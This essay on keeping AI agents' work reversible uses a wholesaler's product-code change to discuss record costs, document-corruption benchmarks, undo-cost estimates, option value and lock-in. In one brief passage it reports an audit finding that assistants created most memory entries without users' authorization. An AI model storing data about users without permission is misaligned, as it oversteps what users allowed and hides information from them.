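Some developers doubt that the detail is worth keeping. According to It's FOSS, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, published a policy on AI assistance with version 7.0 in April 2026. The policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked what anyone gained from this and complained that it gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to "LLM" and reported that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. Another proposed patch, recorded by the testing service syzbot, would delete the attribution section entirely. The Linux kernel's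 *AI Coding Assistants* guide now has no such section, though a human still has to review AI-generated code and take responsibility for it.

Brauner has a point about undoing a single change, because Git can restore the earlier text whoever wrote the new one. The tag would matter if developers discovered that one model had made the same mistake in hundreds of places and wanted to find its other contributions.

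### What full records cost

Old values usually take up little space. The wholesaler's 2,000 pairs of codes would fit in about 40 kilobytes, so deleting them saved almost no storage. Complete transcripts are much larger. If an agent takes 10,000 steps, saving 400 kilobytes of working text at each step requires 4 gigabytes, while saving a one-kilobyte record of each change requires 10 megabytes. An operator can therefore keep the old values for years and the transcripts for only weeks.

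Privacy is a harder problem because transcripts can contain customers' data, confidential documents and passwords. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends removing sensitive content, limiting how long records are kept, or keeping only a summary of where things came from. Users may not know what an agent has stored about them. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 entries in real assistants' memories, 96% of which the assistants had created without the user's authorization.

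Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can also require a company to delete a person's data. A log that nobody can change is good evidence of what an agent did, but the company can't delete a customer's address from it. Deleting the original record is not enough if the address survives in summaries, search indexes or backups. The records that help an operator trace an error also help find these copies, so a company that replaces its sources with summaries makes both tasks harder.

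Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the structure of a record, meaning its entries, connections and order. An auditor could then detect a missing or rearranged entry without seeing private content. The wholesaler could similarly keep addresses out of its permanent log and store them separately under a customer number.

The wholesaler also needs a list of completed deletions, by customer number. Suppose that on day 10 a customer asks the wholesaler to delete her address, and on day 20 somebody restores a backup from day 5. The address comes back unless the wholesaler applies the deletion again. Once the last copy of the address is gone, nobody can undo the agent's earlier edits to it, and the log should mark those edits as irreversible.

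## Detecting small losses that build up over many edits

Even an operator with complete records can lose data if each undo is slightly inexact. Suppose the wholesaler's agent converts product weights to whole ounces for an American customer and later converts them back to grams. A 480-gram tin becomes 17 ounces and then 482 grams, a difference few reviewers would notice.

Repeating this conversion does no further harm, because 482 grams again becomes 17 ounces. But if the agent next converts the weights to tenths of a kilogram and back, and then to ounces and back, the tin's recorded weight goes from 482 grams to 500 and then to 510. It is now 30 grams off, although no single round trip changed it by more than 18.

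If each edit and its reversal together keep 99% of a document, and the losses simply compound, 100 such pairs keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that a small error rate per step compounds across steps that depend on each other. But in their more than 3,100 recorded runs, the mix of errors also changed as tasks got longer, and planning and memory errors became dominant. Compounding the error rate from a short test may therefore give a wrong estimate for a long run.

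### Ten edits and ten reversals

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the loss directly with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It contains 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), several editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't need.

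Every task pairs an edit with its reversal. In one, the model splits a charity's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back together in date order. Some edits would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, so the instructions include saving that order in a separate file.

A test has four steps:

1. The model receives the document and carries out an edit.
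2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives the result and carries out the reversal.
3. A program compares the outcome with the original document.
4. The next pair starts from that outcome, including any damage, until the model has made ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as "0.2 kg" does not. The researchers checked each program by deleting parts of a document. If a tenth of the parts were missing, the score could be at most 90%.

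After ten round trips, the three best of the 19 models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, as measured by this score. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. In Python code, 17 models lost almost nothing, but even the best model kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, structured documents than with prose, so the wholesaler's table of codes is probably safer than its product descriptions.

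Losses were greater in larger documents. In a separate test across five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after ten round trips, but 59.9% of those of about 10,000 tokens. A catalogue of 2,000 products with 20 tokens each would be 40,000 tokens, four times the size of the larger documents.

Laban and colleagues also extended the test to 100 interactions for four models. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%. The losses slowed, but none of the models reached a plateau. Part of the slowdown may come from repetition, since each environment has only a handful of edits. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times, it kept about 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Nearly half of the loss from the repeated edit came in the first round trip.

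These figures describe what happens when a model reverses its own edits. An operator may have to ask an agent to do this when restoring a saved copy would erase later work.

The score also misses some errors, because it measures only whether the content survived the edit, not whether the edit was done well. An AI judge classed about 17% of sampled steps as only partly carried out, and partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be too favorable.

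### Compounding predicts too much loss

If every round trip kept the same share of what was left, the result after ten round trips could be predicted from the result after one. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after the first, so the prediction for ten is 0.968¹⁰, or 72%. The table compares these predictions with Laban and colleagues' measurements.

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
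|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The prediction overstates the loss for all five models, by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but ended 16 points apart, so a single round trip is a poor way to predict the result of a long run.

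One likely reason for the gap is that documents differ in how much they lose. Suppose half of them lose nothing in a round trip and the other half lose 10% each time. The average after one round trip is 95%, and compounding that figure gives 60% after ten. But the first half would still have everything and the second half would have 35%, so the actual average would be 67%. Repeated edits probably add to the gap, because the same edit does less damage the second time.

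### Most of the loss comes from a few large failures

Most of the loss came from large drops in single round trips rather than from small losses compounding. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score fell by at least 10 points. Such failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of the loss for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. In many other round trips, these models reproduced the document almost perfectly.

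Their figures also show how much the small losses lowered scores. Over ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores dropped by an average of 22.2 points per run. Critical failures accounted for 19.2 of those points, which leaves 3 for all the smaller drops together. The same subtraction gives about 4 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 6 for GPT 5.4. The 10-point limit for critical failures is arbitrary, and a 9-point drop is hardly small, so gradual loss may have been even lower.

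An average loss of 19% is therefore a misleading forecast for any one document. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no critical failure. The chance that a large failure has already happened is mainly what builds up over a long run, and it rose from 6.5% after the first round trip to 38% after the tenth.

Small losses still matter to an operator because they are harder to see. If an edit damages 6 of the wholesaler's 2,000 products, a clerk who checks 20 products at random has about a 6% chance of finding a damaged one.

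Large failures can also be hard to see. In weaker models, most of the loss came from missing content, which somebody might notice because the document gets shorter. In the two Claude models, only 22% to 27% of the loss did. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, so counting the rows in a catalogue would miss most of the damage.

### Would better tools have prevented the loss?

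In the main test, the models had to write out the whole document again for every edit. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic set of tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python. The tools lowered their scores by about 6 points on average and 3 for GPT 5.4.

In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News thread about the paper, the software developer Simon Willison objected that these tools barely changed the task, because a model that reads a file and then writes the whole file back is still copying everything. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert one piece of text and leave the rest unchanged. The models could have written Python programs to do this, but GPT 5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits.

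Willison's objection seems right about the tools, and some evidence suggests that targeted edits work better. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares ways of correcting configuration files. When models rewrote the whole file, a small model scored 0.024 out of 1 and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.976. The score was 1.000 when the model only named the value to change and an ordinary program made the edit.

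But targeted edits need a reliable tool. When the models themselves wrote out the list of changed lines, a strict program rejected nearly all of the lists because they didn't match the file exactly. A more tolerant program would accept more of them but might change the wrong thing without warning. And many tasks in DELEGATE-52, such as reorganizing a ledger, affect the whole document, so replacing one value at a time would not be enough.

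Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, accepts part of the criticism. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the losses with checking, specialized tools and human oversight. It gives no measurements of such systems.

The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and there seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for later ones. Later models probably score higher, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. The general problem persists, though. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks published in July, found that agents did substantially worse when they had to track more changes and preserve the document's structure.

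### Errors in steps that change something

An agent reads files, searches and plans between edits, and errors in those steps may matter less. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed recorded runs of agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They separated steps that changed the environment, such as rebooking a flight, from steps that did not, and looked at where the agents departed from a correct course.

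Each additional departure in a step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% for the airline and up to 96% for the retailer. Departures in other steps had little or no effect. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1, and a 92% cut reduces them to 0.32 to 1, a chance of about 24%. The 92% and 96% figures are the largest effects among the leading models studied, so a typical effect may be smaller.

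Cuadron and colleagues then built a safeguard that makes the agent check and reconsider before each change and tidies its working text. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% for the airline and 11% for the retailer, and Claude's by 9% and 7%. An operator with limited time for checking should therefore probably spend it on the steps that change something.

### Agents that maintain one codebase

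Programmers routinely build on earlier code, so coding tasks can test for gradual decay without artificial reversals. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new requirement. No agent completed a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages.

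They also measured the code itself for "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated, and "verbosity", the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one case, an agent kept adding to a program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240.

Human-written code also decays, but more slowly. Erosion rose in 53% of 473 open-source projects, and the typical increase between sampled versions was about a fifth of the agents' average increase per stage. Telling agents to avoid bad habits made their initial code cleaner but generally didn't slow the decline.

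Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that carries agents' code forward across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

The evidence so far does not show that untidy code caused the later failures. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three tasks from real projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own. The comparison covers 1,996 pairs across five coding systems and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

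Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. The table splits that drop by whether the agent's starting code already failed a test from an earlier task.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
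|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Pan and colleagues found that the agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers' when the earlier tests still passed, so the losses came from specific failures that nobody had fixed. In 28% of the cases with an earlier failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so some of the losses came from unfinished work.

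This resembles the result for documents, where most of the loss also came from identifiable failures. But the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three tasks may be too few for untidy code to matter. Erosion could still cause significant problems over a hundred tasks.

The agents almost never repaired an old failure while working on a new task (1.9%), and they also did worse on the new task. An operator should therefore run all the earlier tests after each task and deal with any failure before the agent continues.

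### Checking for losses during a run

Most business documents have no tests, but the wholesaler can use the method of DELEGATE-52 to check its catalogue:

1. Before the run, save a copy of the catalogue that the agent can't change and that will last longer than the run.
2. List what the agent may change and what must stay the same. If the agent's job is to replace product codes, then box sizes, barcodes and suppliers should not change.
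3. Write a program that compares those fields with the saved copy and ignores harmless differences, such as the order of the rows.
4. Test the program by deleting some products from a copy and altering others. It should report all of them.
5. Have the agent carry out typical edits and reversals on another copy, and compare the result with the original.
6. During the real run, repeat the comparison at set intervals, for example after every ten edits.

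Comparing the plain text of each document with an earlier saved version is a reasonable start, and one commenter on Hacker News has automated this. But it can report too many differences. Another commenter described a model that was supposed to update the comment at the top of each file but also changed the invisible characters at the end of every line. A text comparison can then mark every line as changed, which would hide a wrong price among thousands of harmless differences.

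Asking a model whether two versions of a document mean the same thing is not a good substitute. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own scores for versions of similar length. Models used this way tended to rate damaged documents too highly because these still looked much like the originals.

The trial on a copy should use the full catalogue, several different edits and many round trips, since small documents and repeated edits make an agent look better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its first round trips. If every round trip had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the wholesaler would need 35 of them for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Somebody should check the edited version before the agent reverses it, because an agent that does nothing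 will pass the comparison.

The comparison in step 6 should include the original as well as the previous version, since each small change in a series can look harmless. If the comparison shows six wrong box sizes, the wholesaler can copy those six values back from the saved catalogue and keep the rest of the agent's work. The wholesaler should also correct any orders that used the wrong sizes.

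## Estimating what it would cost to undo the run

A change is practically irreversible when it can be undone but undoing it costs more than anyone would pay. Copying six box sizes back from a saved catalogue takes a few minutes. Recovering 2,000 old product codes from invoices, after the saved table has expired, could take a clerk a month. An owner who mildly dislikes both changes would pay for the first repair but not the second.

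### The cheapest way back and the guaranteed way back

Canonaco and colleagues add costs to the planning theory of reversible actions. In their models an action can have several outcomes, and nobody knows in advance which will happen. They define two budgets for undoing an action:

- The weak budget is the cost of the cheapest way back that could succeed. If the action has several possible outcomes, the budget has to cover the most expensive of them, because nobody can choose the outcome.
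- The strong budget is the most that going back could cost under a plan that is certain to succeed, whatever happens along the way.

Some actions have an undo plan that always succeeds eventually but has no upper limit on its cost, because the agent may have to repeat some of the steps any number of times.

In one example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to get back to the point where the item was in the cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units and every other step costs 1.

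1. Before the item ships, the agent cancels the order (1), searches for the item again (1) and puts it in the cart (1), which costs 3.
2. After the item ships, the agent returns it (10), searches (1) and puts it in the cart (1), which costs 12.

The weak budget for placing the order is therefore 12. There is no finite strong budget, because the item may sell out just before the agent puts it in the cart. The agent then has to search again, and this can happen any number of times.

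The guarantee also depends on the assumption that a step that can succeed will eventually succeed if the agent keeps trying. If the shop has permanently stopped selling the item, the agent cannot return to the earlier state.

A cost with no upper limit can still be low on average. If each attempt to put the item in the cart had a 50% chance of working, the agent would need two attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The average cost of going back would be 5 before shipping and 14 after. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages, because their models contain no probabilities, but an operator with records of past attempts could estimate them.

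The cost of undoing the run also depends heavily on which state the owner would accept. A customer who only wants the money back doesn't need the item in the cart again, so going back costs 1 before shipping and 10 after, and the missing upper limit is no longer a problem.

### A test on 1,871 actions

Canonaco and colleagues computed these budgets for 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, counting each step as 1 unit. An action received a certificate if their software found a way back that works from every state where the action can run.

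| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Weak certificate and a finite strong budget | 383 |
| Weak certificate and a guaranteed return with no upper limit on cost | 506 |
| Weak certificate only | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

In total, 900 actions received a weak certificate. None of the 383 with a finite strong budget needed more than two steps to undo.

The figure of 506 is less informative than it looks, because 504 of those actions come from a single air travel problem. In the other 19 problems, 383 of the 396 actions with a weak certificate also had a finite strong budget. Still, under a theory without costs, the 504 actions fall in the same class as actions that anyone can undo in one step.

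The software considered only ways back that involve the facts the original action checks. It may therefore have missed easier ways to undo some actions, and some of the 506 may have an upper limit after all. The actions also come from planning puzzles, so the proportions are weak evidence about business software.

Before searching for a full plan, their software calculated a minimum cost for any way back. For 788 of the 1,178 actions it could test, the minimum was more than 1 unit, which ruled out a budget of 1. This check typically took less than a tenth of a second, compared with about four seconds to find a strong budget. An operator can easily do the same and skip a detailed estimate if the unavoidable costs alone are more than going back is worth.

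The paper also proves that several plans for undoing the same action from different starting states can be joined into one plan that costs no more than the costliest of them. This bound doesn't cover a whole run, because every action in the run has to be undone and the costs add up. Twenty actions with a strong budget of 3 each could cost 60 to undo. The real figure might be far lower if restoring one saved copy reverses all twenty at once, or far higher if undoing the run means dealing with everyone who has used the results.

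### A formula for the whole run

The cost of undoing a run at a given moment is roughly

U = A + D + P + R + L

where

- A is the work of reversing the agent's own actions,
- D is the work of changing or redoing whatever depends on them,
- P is the cost of settling with people and organisations that have relied on the result,
- R is the work of rebuilding lost records,
- L is the value of later work that the undo destroys.

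The table applies this to the wholesaler's product codes, with invented figures in hours.

| Day | A | D | P | R | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 20 | 1 | 12 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| 35 | 1 | 12 | 72 | 167 | 0 | 252 |

On day 2, undoing the run only requires restoring the old codes from the saved table and checking them. By day 10, it takes 4 hours for each of three programs to change the setting, move any data entered under the new codes and test the result. By day 20, it takes 6 hours for each of twelve suppliers to cover phone calls, relabelling and corrected invoices. On day 35, the saved table is gone, and identifying 2,000 products at 5 minutes each takes about 167 hours.

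The agent replaced the codes on day 1 and didn't touch them again, so none of this increase comes from its own actions. The work needed to undo the run rises by about 7 hours a day between day 10 and day 20, then by 167 hours overnight when the table expires.

L is zero because the wholesaler moves later work, such as the stock count, to the old codes instead of deleting it. For each piece of later work, the operator should count the cost of moving it or the value lost by deleting it, whichever is lower.

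Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A clerk can look up twenty products in old invoices, time the work and multiply, but suppliers are harder to predict. If all twelve agree on the first call, P might be 12 hours instead of 72. If one refuses, no number of hours is certain to be enough. In the terms of Canonaco and colleagues, the operator can estimate a weak budget for P but not a finite strong one. The total is also more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out uses that nobody recorded.

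The run becomes practically irreversible when undoing it costs the wholesaler more than going back is worth. At 40 euros an hour, undoing the change costs 3,400 euros on day 20 and about 10,100 on day 35. If the old codes would save the wholesaler 5,000 euros, the change became practically irreversible on day 31. If the new codes lead staff to ship the wrong chemicals, going back may be worth 50,000 euros, and the change is still recoverable on day 35. An operator therefore can't set one limit on undo cost that suits every reason for going back.

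### What keeping the way back open is worth

On day 14 the wholesaler doesn't yet know whether it will want to undo the run. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced a method for such decisions in 1974. They asked whether to preserve or develop land when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain.

An owner who waits before developing can learn more and then choose whichever option turns out better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that analysts had usually left out the value of being able to do this, because they compared only the average benefits of developing and preserving. This option value is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the result of the best choice available without learning. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the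 owner disliking risk.

Suppose the wholesaler can either tell its suppliers on day 14 that the new codes are final, or ask them to wait two weeks for a stocktake. The codes have a 70% chance of saving 10,000 euros and a 30% chance of causing mix-ups costing 20,000 euros, and the stocktake will show which. Suppose also, for simplicity, that going back costs nothing until the suppliers print and is impossible afterwards.

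1. Announcing now is worth 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 20,000 = 1,000 euros on average.
2. If the wholesaler waits, it keeps the codes only if they work. That is worth 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,000 euros.
3. The option value is 7,000 − 1,000 = 6,000 euros, which is the most the wholesaler should pay for the delay.

This changes if the wholesaler can still go back after the suppliers print, at the estimated day 20 cost of 3,400 euros. Announcing now is then worth 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 3,400 = 5,980 euros, and waiting is worth only 1,020 euros more. An operator should pay less to postpone a step if undoing it later would cost less.

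The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the owner can't learn anything in the meantime. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, as in the chapter's example of climate policy, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. The wholesaler has a smaller version of this problem because it loses the saved table if it waits beyond day 31.

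The OECD chapter also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which option value mattered much less to the decision than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. An operator with only a vague idea of its undo cost should probably improve that estimate before trying to estimate option value.

### Is it bad to be locked in?

Some economists argue that a whole industry can get stuck with an inferior choice because reversing it would cost too much. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as an example. An inventor arrived at the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and newer designs soon made the layout unnecessary. Even so, it was becoming the standard by the mid-1890s.

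David gives three reasons. Typists' training had to match the machines. Each additional QWERTY machine or typist made the layout more attractive to the next buyer or student. And retraining typists was expensive, while changing keyboards kept getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. He draws on work by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues, who showed mathematically that if each adoption makes the next more likely, and the effect is strong enough, one option ends up with nearly the whole market, and early chance events can decide which one.

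The wholesaler's codes have all three features. Its programs are cheap to convert, as the typewriters were, but retraining its clerks and suppliers would cost more, as it would have for the typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists often confuse three forms of "path dependence", in which an early choice affects the choices available later:

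- Leaving the chosen path would be costly, but the path is as good as any other. The new codes work as well as the old ones.
- The choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known. The new codes cause mix-ups that no test would have predicted.
- A better choice was feasible, and people knew enough to make it, but they didn't. The wholesaler knew that the saved table would expire and could have kept it for almost nothing.

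Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last of these as a real inefficiency. If switching costs more than it gains, staying is the right decision. They also call the keyboard story highly problematic as evidence. They don't accept the claim, which David repeats, that US Navy experiments showed retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. They were still disputing the evidence for lock-in almost two decades later, in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013).

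The objection seems right about decisions that are already settled. A wholesaler that is happy with its new codes loses nothing by being unable to go back. But while the agent is still working, the wholesaler doesn't know whether it will be happy, so the rising cost of undoing the run matters even if it never goes back.

A related idea in programming is technical debt, the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution. The interest is the extra effort every later change needs. In the wholesaler's case, the quick solution was to let every program and scanner accept only the new codes. Making them accept both old and new codes might have taken 8 hours on day 1. It would have saved up to 84 of the 85 hours needed to go back on day 20, because neither the programs nor the suppliers would have had to switch back at once. The extra work is worth doing if the chance of going back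 is more than about 10% (8/84).

Large companies carry many such debts. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes old software tools that are worth replacing, but never urgently enough to compete with new features. The tools still work, and replacing one takes days of effort in each code repository, so they stay.

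### Will better agents make undoing cheap?

If agents can do in minutes what takes a programmer days, much that is now irreversible in practice may become reversible. Agents are improving quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the length of the benchmark tasks that leading agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

There seem to be no published measurements of what it costs to undo an agent's run. The closest evidence comes from migrations, in which programmers move existing software to a new language, library or tool, and here the cost of writing the changes has become very low:

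- In an industrial case described in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved features out of an old system for an average of $4.19 each, in just under five minutes.
- *MigrateLib* (2025) replaces one Python library with another. Its most expensive test case, measured by the amount of text the model processed, cost an estimated $0.38.
- Google used AI in 39 migrations, and the participants reported that these took about half as long as before, according to *SDAD* (2026).

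But writing the changes is only part of the work. Bloomberg's project shows this best, because Corchero and colleagues tracked what happened to the changes. Their software proposed 2,333 changes in two campaigns, and the teams that owned the code decided whether to accept them. The table shows the status of the changes at least two months after each was proposed.

| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
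|---|---|---|
| Checks before the owners saw the change | Full build and tests | Basic checks only |
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Owners accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Owners rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

For the C++ changes, the model worked for about 48 seconds on average, compared with an estimated two days for a person doing the whole migration by hand. Yet most of the proposals were still waiting for a decision. Corchero and colleagues conclude that producing a change with less effort doesn't reduce the work for its owners, who still have to review, test and deploy it. Acceptance was higher where software could check the change first, although the two campaigns also differed in other ways.

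These figures probably understate what agents could do for an urgent undo. The migrations had no deadline, but a team with a broken catalogue would look at a proposed fix the same day. Some rejected changes were also useful. The owners of 51 repositories rejected the Python change, but in 34 of those repositories they later did the migration themselves, and in 14 of the 34 they reused most of the AI's work.

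An undo can also be easier to check than a migration. *CodeMeepo* (2026) cites reports from practitioners that the main cost of moving software to another language is establishing that it still behaves like the original. If there is a saved copy of the original, a program can compare the restored version with it in seconds. Without a saved copy or good tests, checking an undo presents the same problem as checking a migration. *MigrateLib*, for example, can't check its own result if a project has no tests.

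Agents lower some terms of the undo-cost formula much more than others. The next table gives a guess for day 35 of the wholesaler's run. The figures are again invented and are in hours of people's time.

| Term | Without agents | With agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reversing the actions | 1 | 1 | Most of this is already a final check by a person |
| D, dependent work | 12 | 3 | Agents change and test the programs, and people review the result |
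| P, people who relied on it | 72 | 60 | Agents can write the letters, but suppliers still have to agree and relabel boxes |
| R, lost records | 167 | 20 | Agents search the invoices, and a clerk checks a sample |
| L, later work destroyed | 0 | 0 | The wholesaler already moves later work instead of deleting it |
| Total | 252 | 84 | |

The total falls by two thirds, but the suppliers' share of it rises from 29% to 71%. As with the typewriters, it becomes cheaper to convert the machines but hardly any cheaper to convert the people. The saving on records is also limited, because agents can't find an old code that isn't written down anywhere.

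Cheaper agents will also make more changes that somebody may later want to undo. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that total cost depends on how much use grows as the unit price falls. If agents halve the cost of undoing each change but make four times as many changes, undoing the whole run costs twice as much.

Malo and colleagues divide the cost of building software into writing it, checking it, moving to it, running it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures. They expect better agents to reduce the cost of writing, but leave open whether checking, maintenance and failures will get cheaper. Until somebody measures this, an operator can reasonably use today's agent prices for work that agents do and check on its own systems, but should keep the human estimate for anything that needs another organisation's consent.

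## Choosing what each step is compared with

Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to shorten the catalogue by hiding products that hardly sell. Every working day the agent proposes ten, and a reviewer checks their sales and approves. Anyone can make a hidden product visible again with one click. After 60 working days, the agent has hidden 600 of the 2,000 products. Some customers have left because they can no longer find the odd hinge or fuse they used to come for, and the wholesaler has lost their paint orders too.

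The reviewer would have refused a proposal to hide 600 products at once. But the agent never proposed that, and each day's catalogue was almost the same as the previous day's.

A limit on each proposal wouldn't have helped much. If the agent may hide at most 1% of the visible products at a time, a proposal to hide ten is within the limit until fewer than 1,000 remain visible. By then the agent has hidden more than half the catalogue.

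### Small decisions and shifting baselines

Kahn (1966) described this problem in markets in *The tyranny of small decisions*. He got the idea when Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers who drove or flew were each deciding about one journey, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose x, so that the market produces 100x. The same people might have voted against 100x if asked about it directly.

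In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a related problem, now known as the shifting baseline. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The stocks had already shrunk by then, so no generation measured the whole loss.

The wholesaler could have both problems. If a new reviewer takes over on day 41, when 1,600 products are visible, that number will seem like the normal size of the catalogue.

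### Quinn's self-torturer

Kahn's travellers decided separately, and Pauly's scientists had never seen the original stocks. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a case in which one person makes every decision and knows exactly where they lead. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the rules are:

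1. Once a week he may try out all the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was.
2. He then either leaves the dial alone or moves it up one setting, for which he gets $10,000.
3. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next.
4. He may never move the dial back down.

Each week, moving up seems the right choice, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After about 19 years, he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that his preferences form a loop, because he prefers every setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

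Some philosophers reply that he should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Michael Bratman argues that a rational planner doesn't abandon a plan just because something else now looks better, if they would later regret abandoning it. If the man moves his stopping point up once for $10,000, he will have the same reason to move it again next week.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think the self-torturer doesn't need a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare him to someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo. One more second of surfing never prevents the memo from getting done, and no particular second is the right one to stop at, but the writer still has to stop in time to finish.

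Others deny that the steps are harmless. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, suppose that the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, his descriptions must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That difference would be evidence that the second setting is more painful, even if he can't feel the increase in a single comparison.

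Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels now. They also give the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. No cigarette is then a worse trade than the one before. Likewise, the 200th action in a long run by an agent may be no more likely to be irreversible than the first.

*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) gives a more general argument that some step must make things worse. At first, $10,000 is worth more to the man than avoiding a little extra pain. As he gets richer, each payment is worth less to him, until it no longer makes up for the pain. So there is a best setting, and every step beyond it is a mistake, even if a small one.

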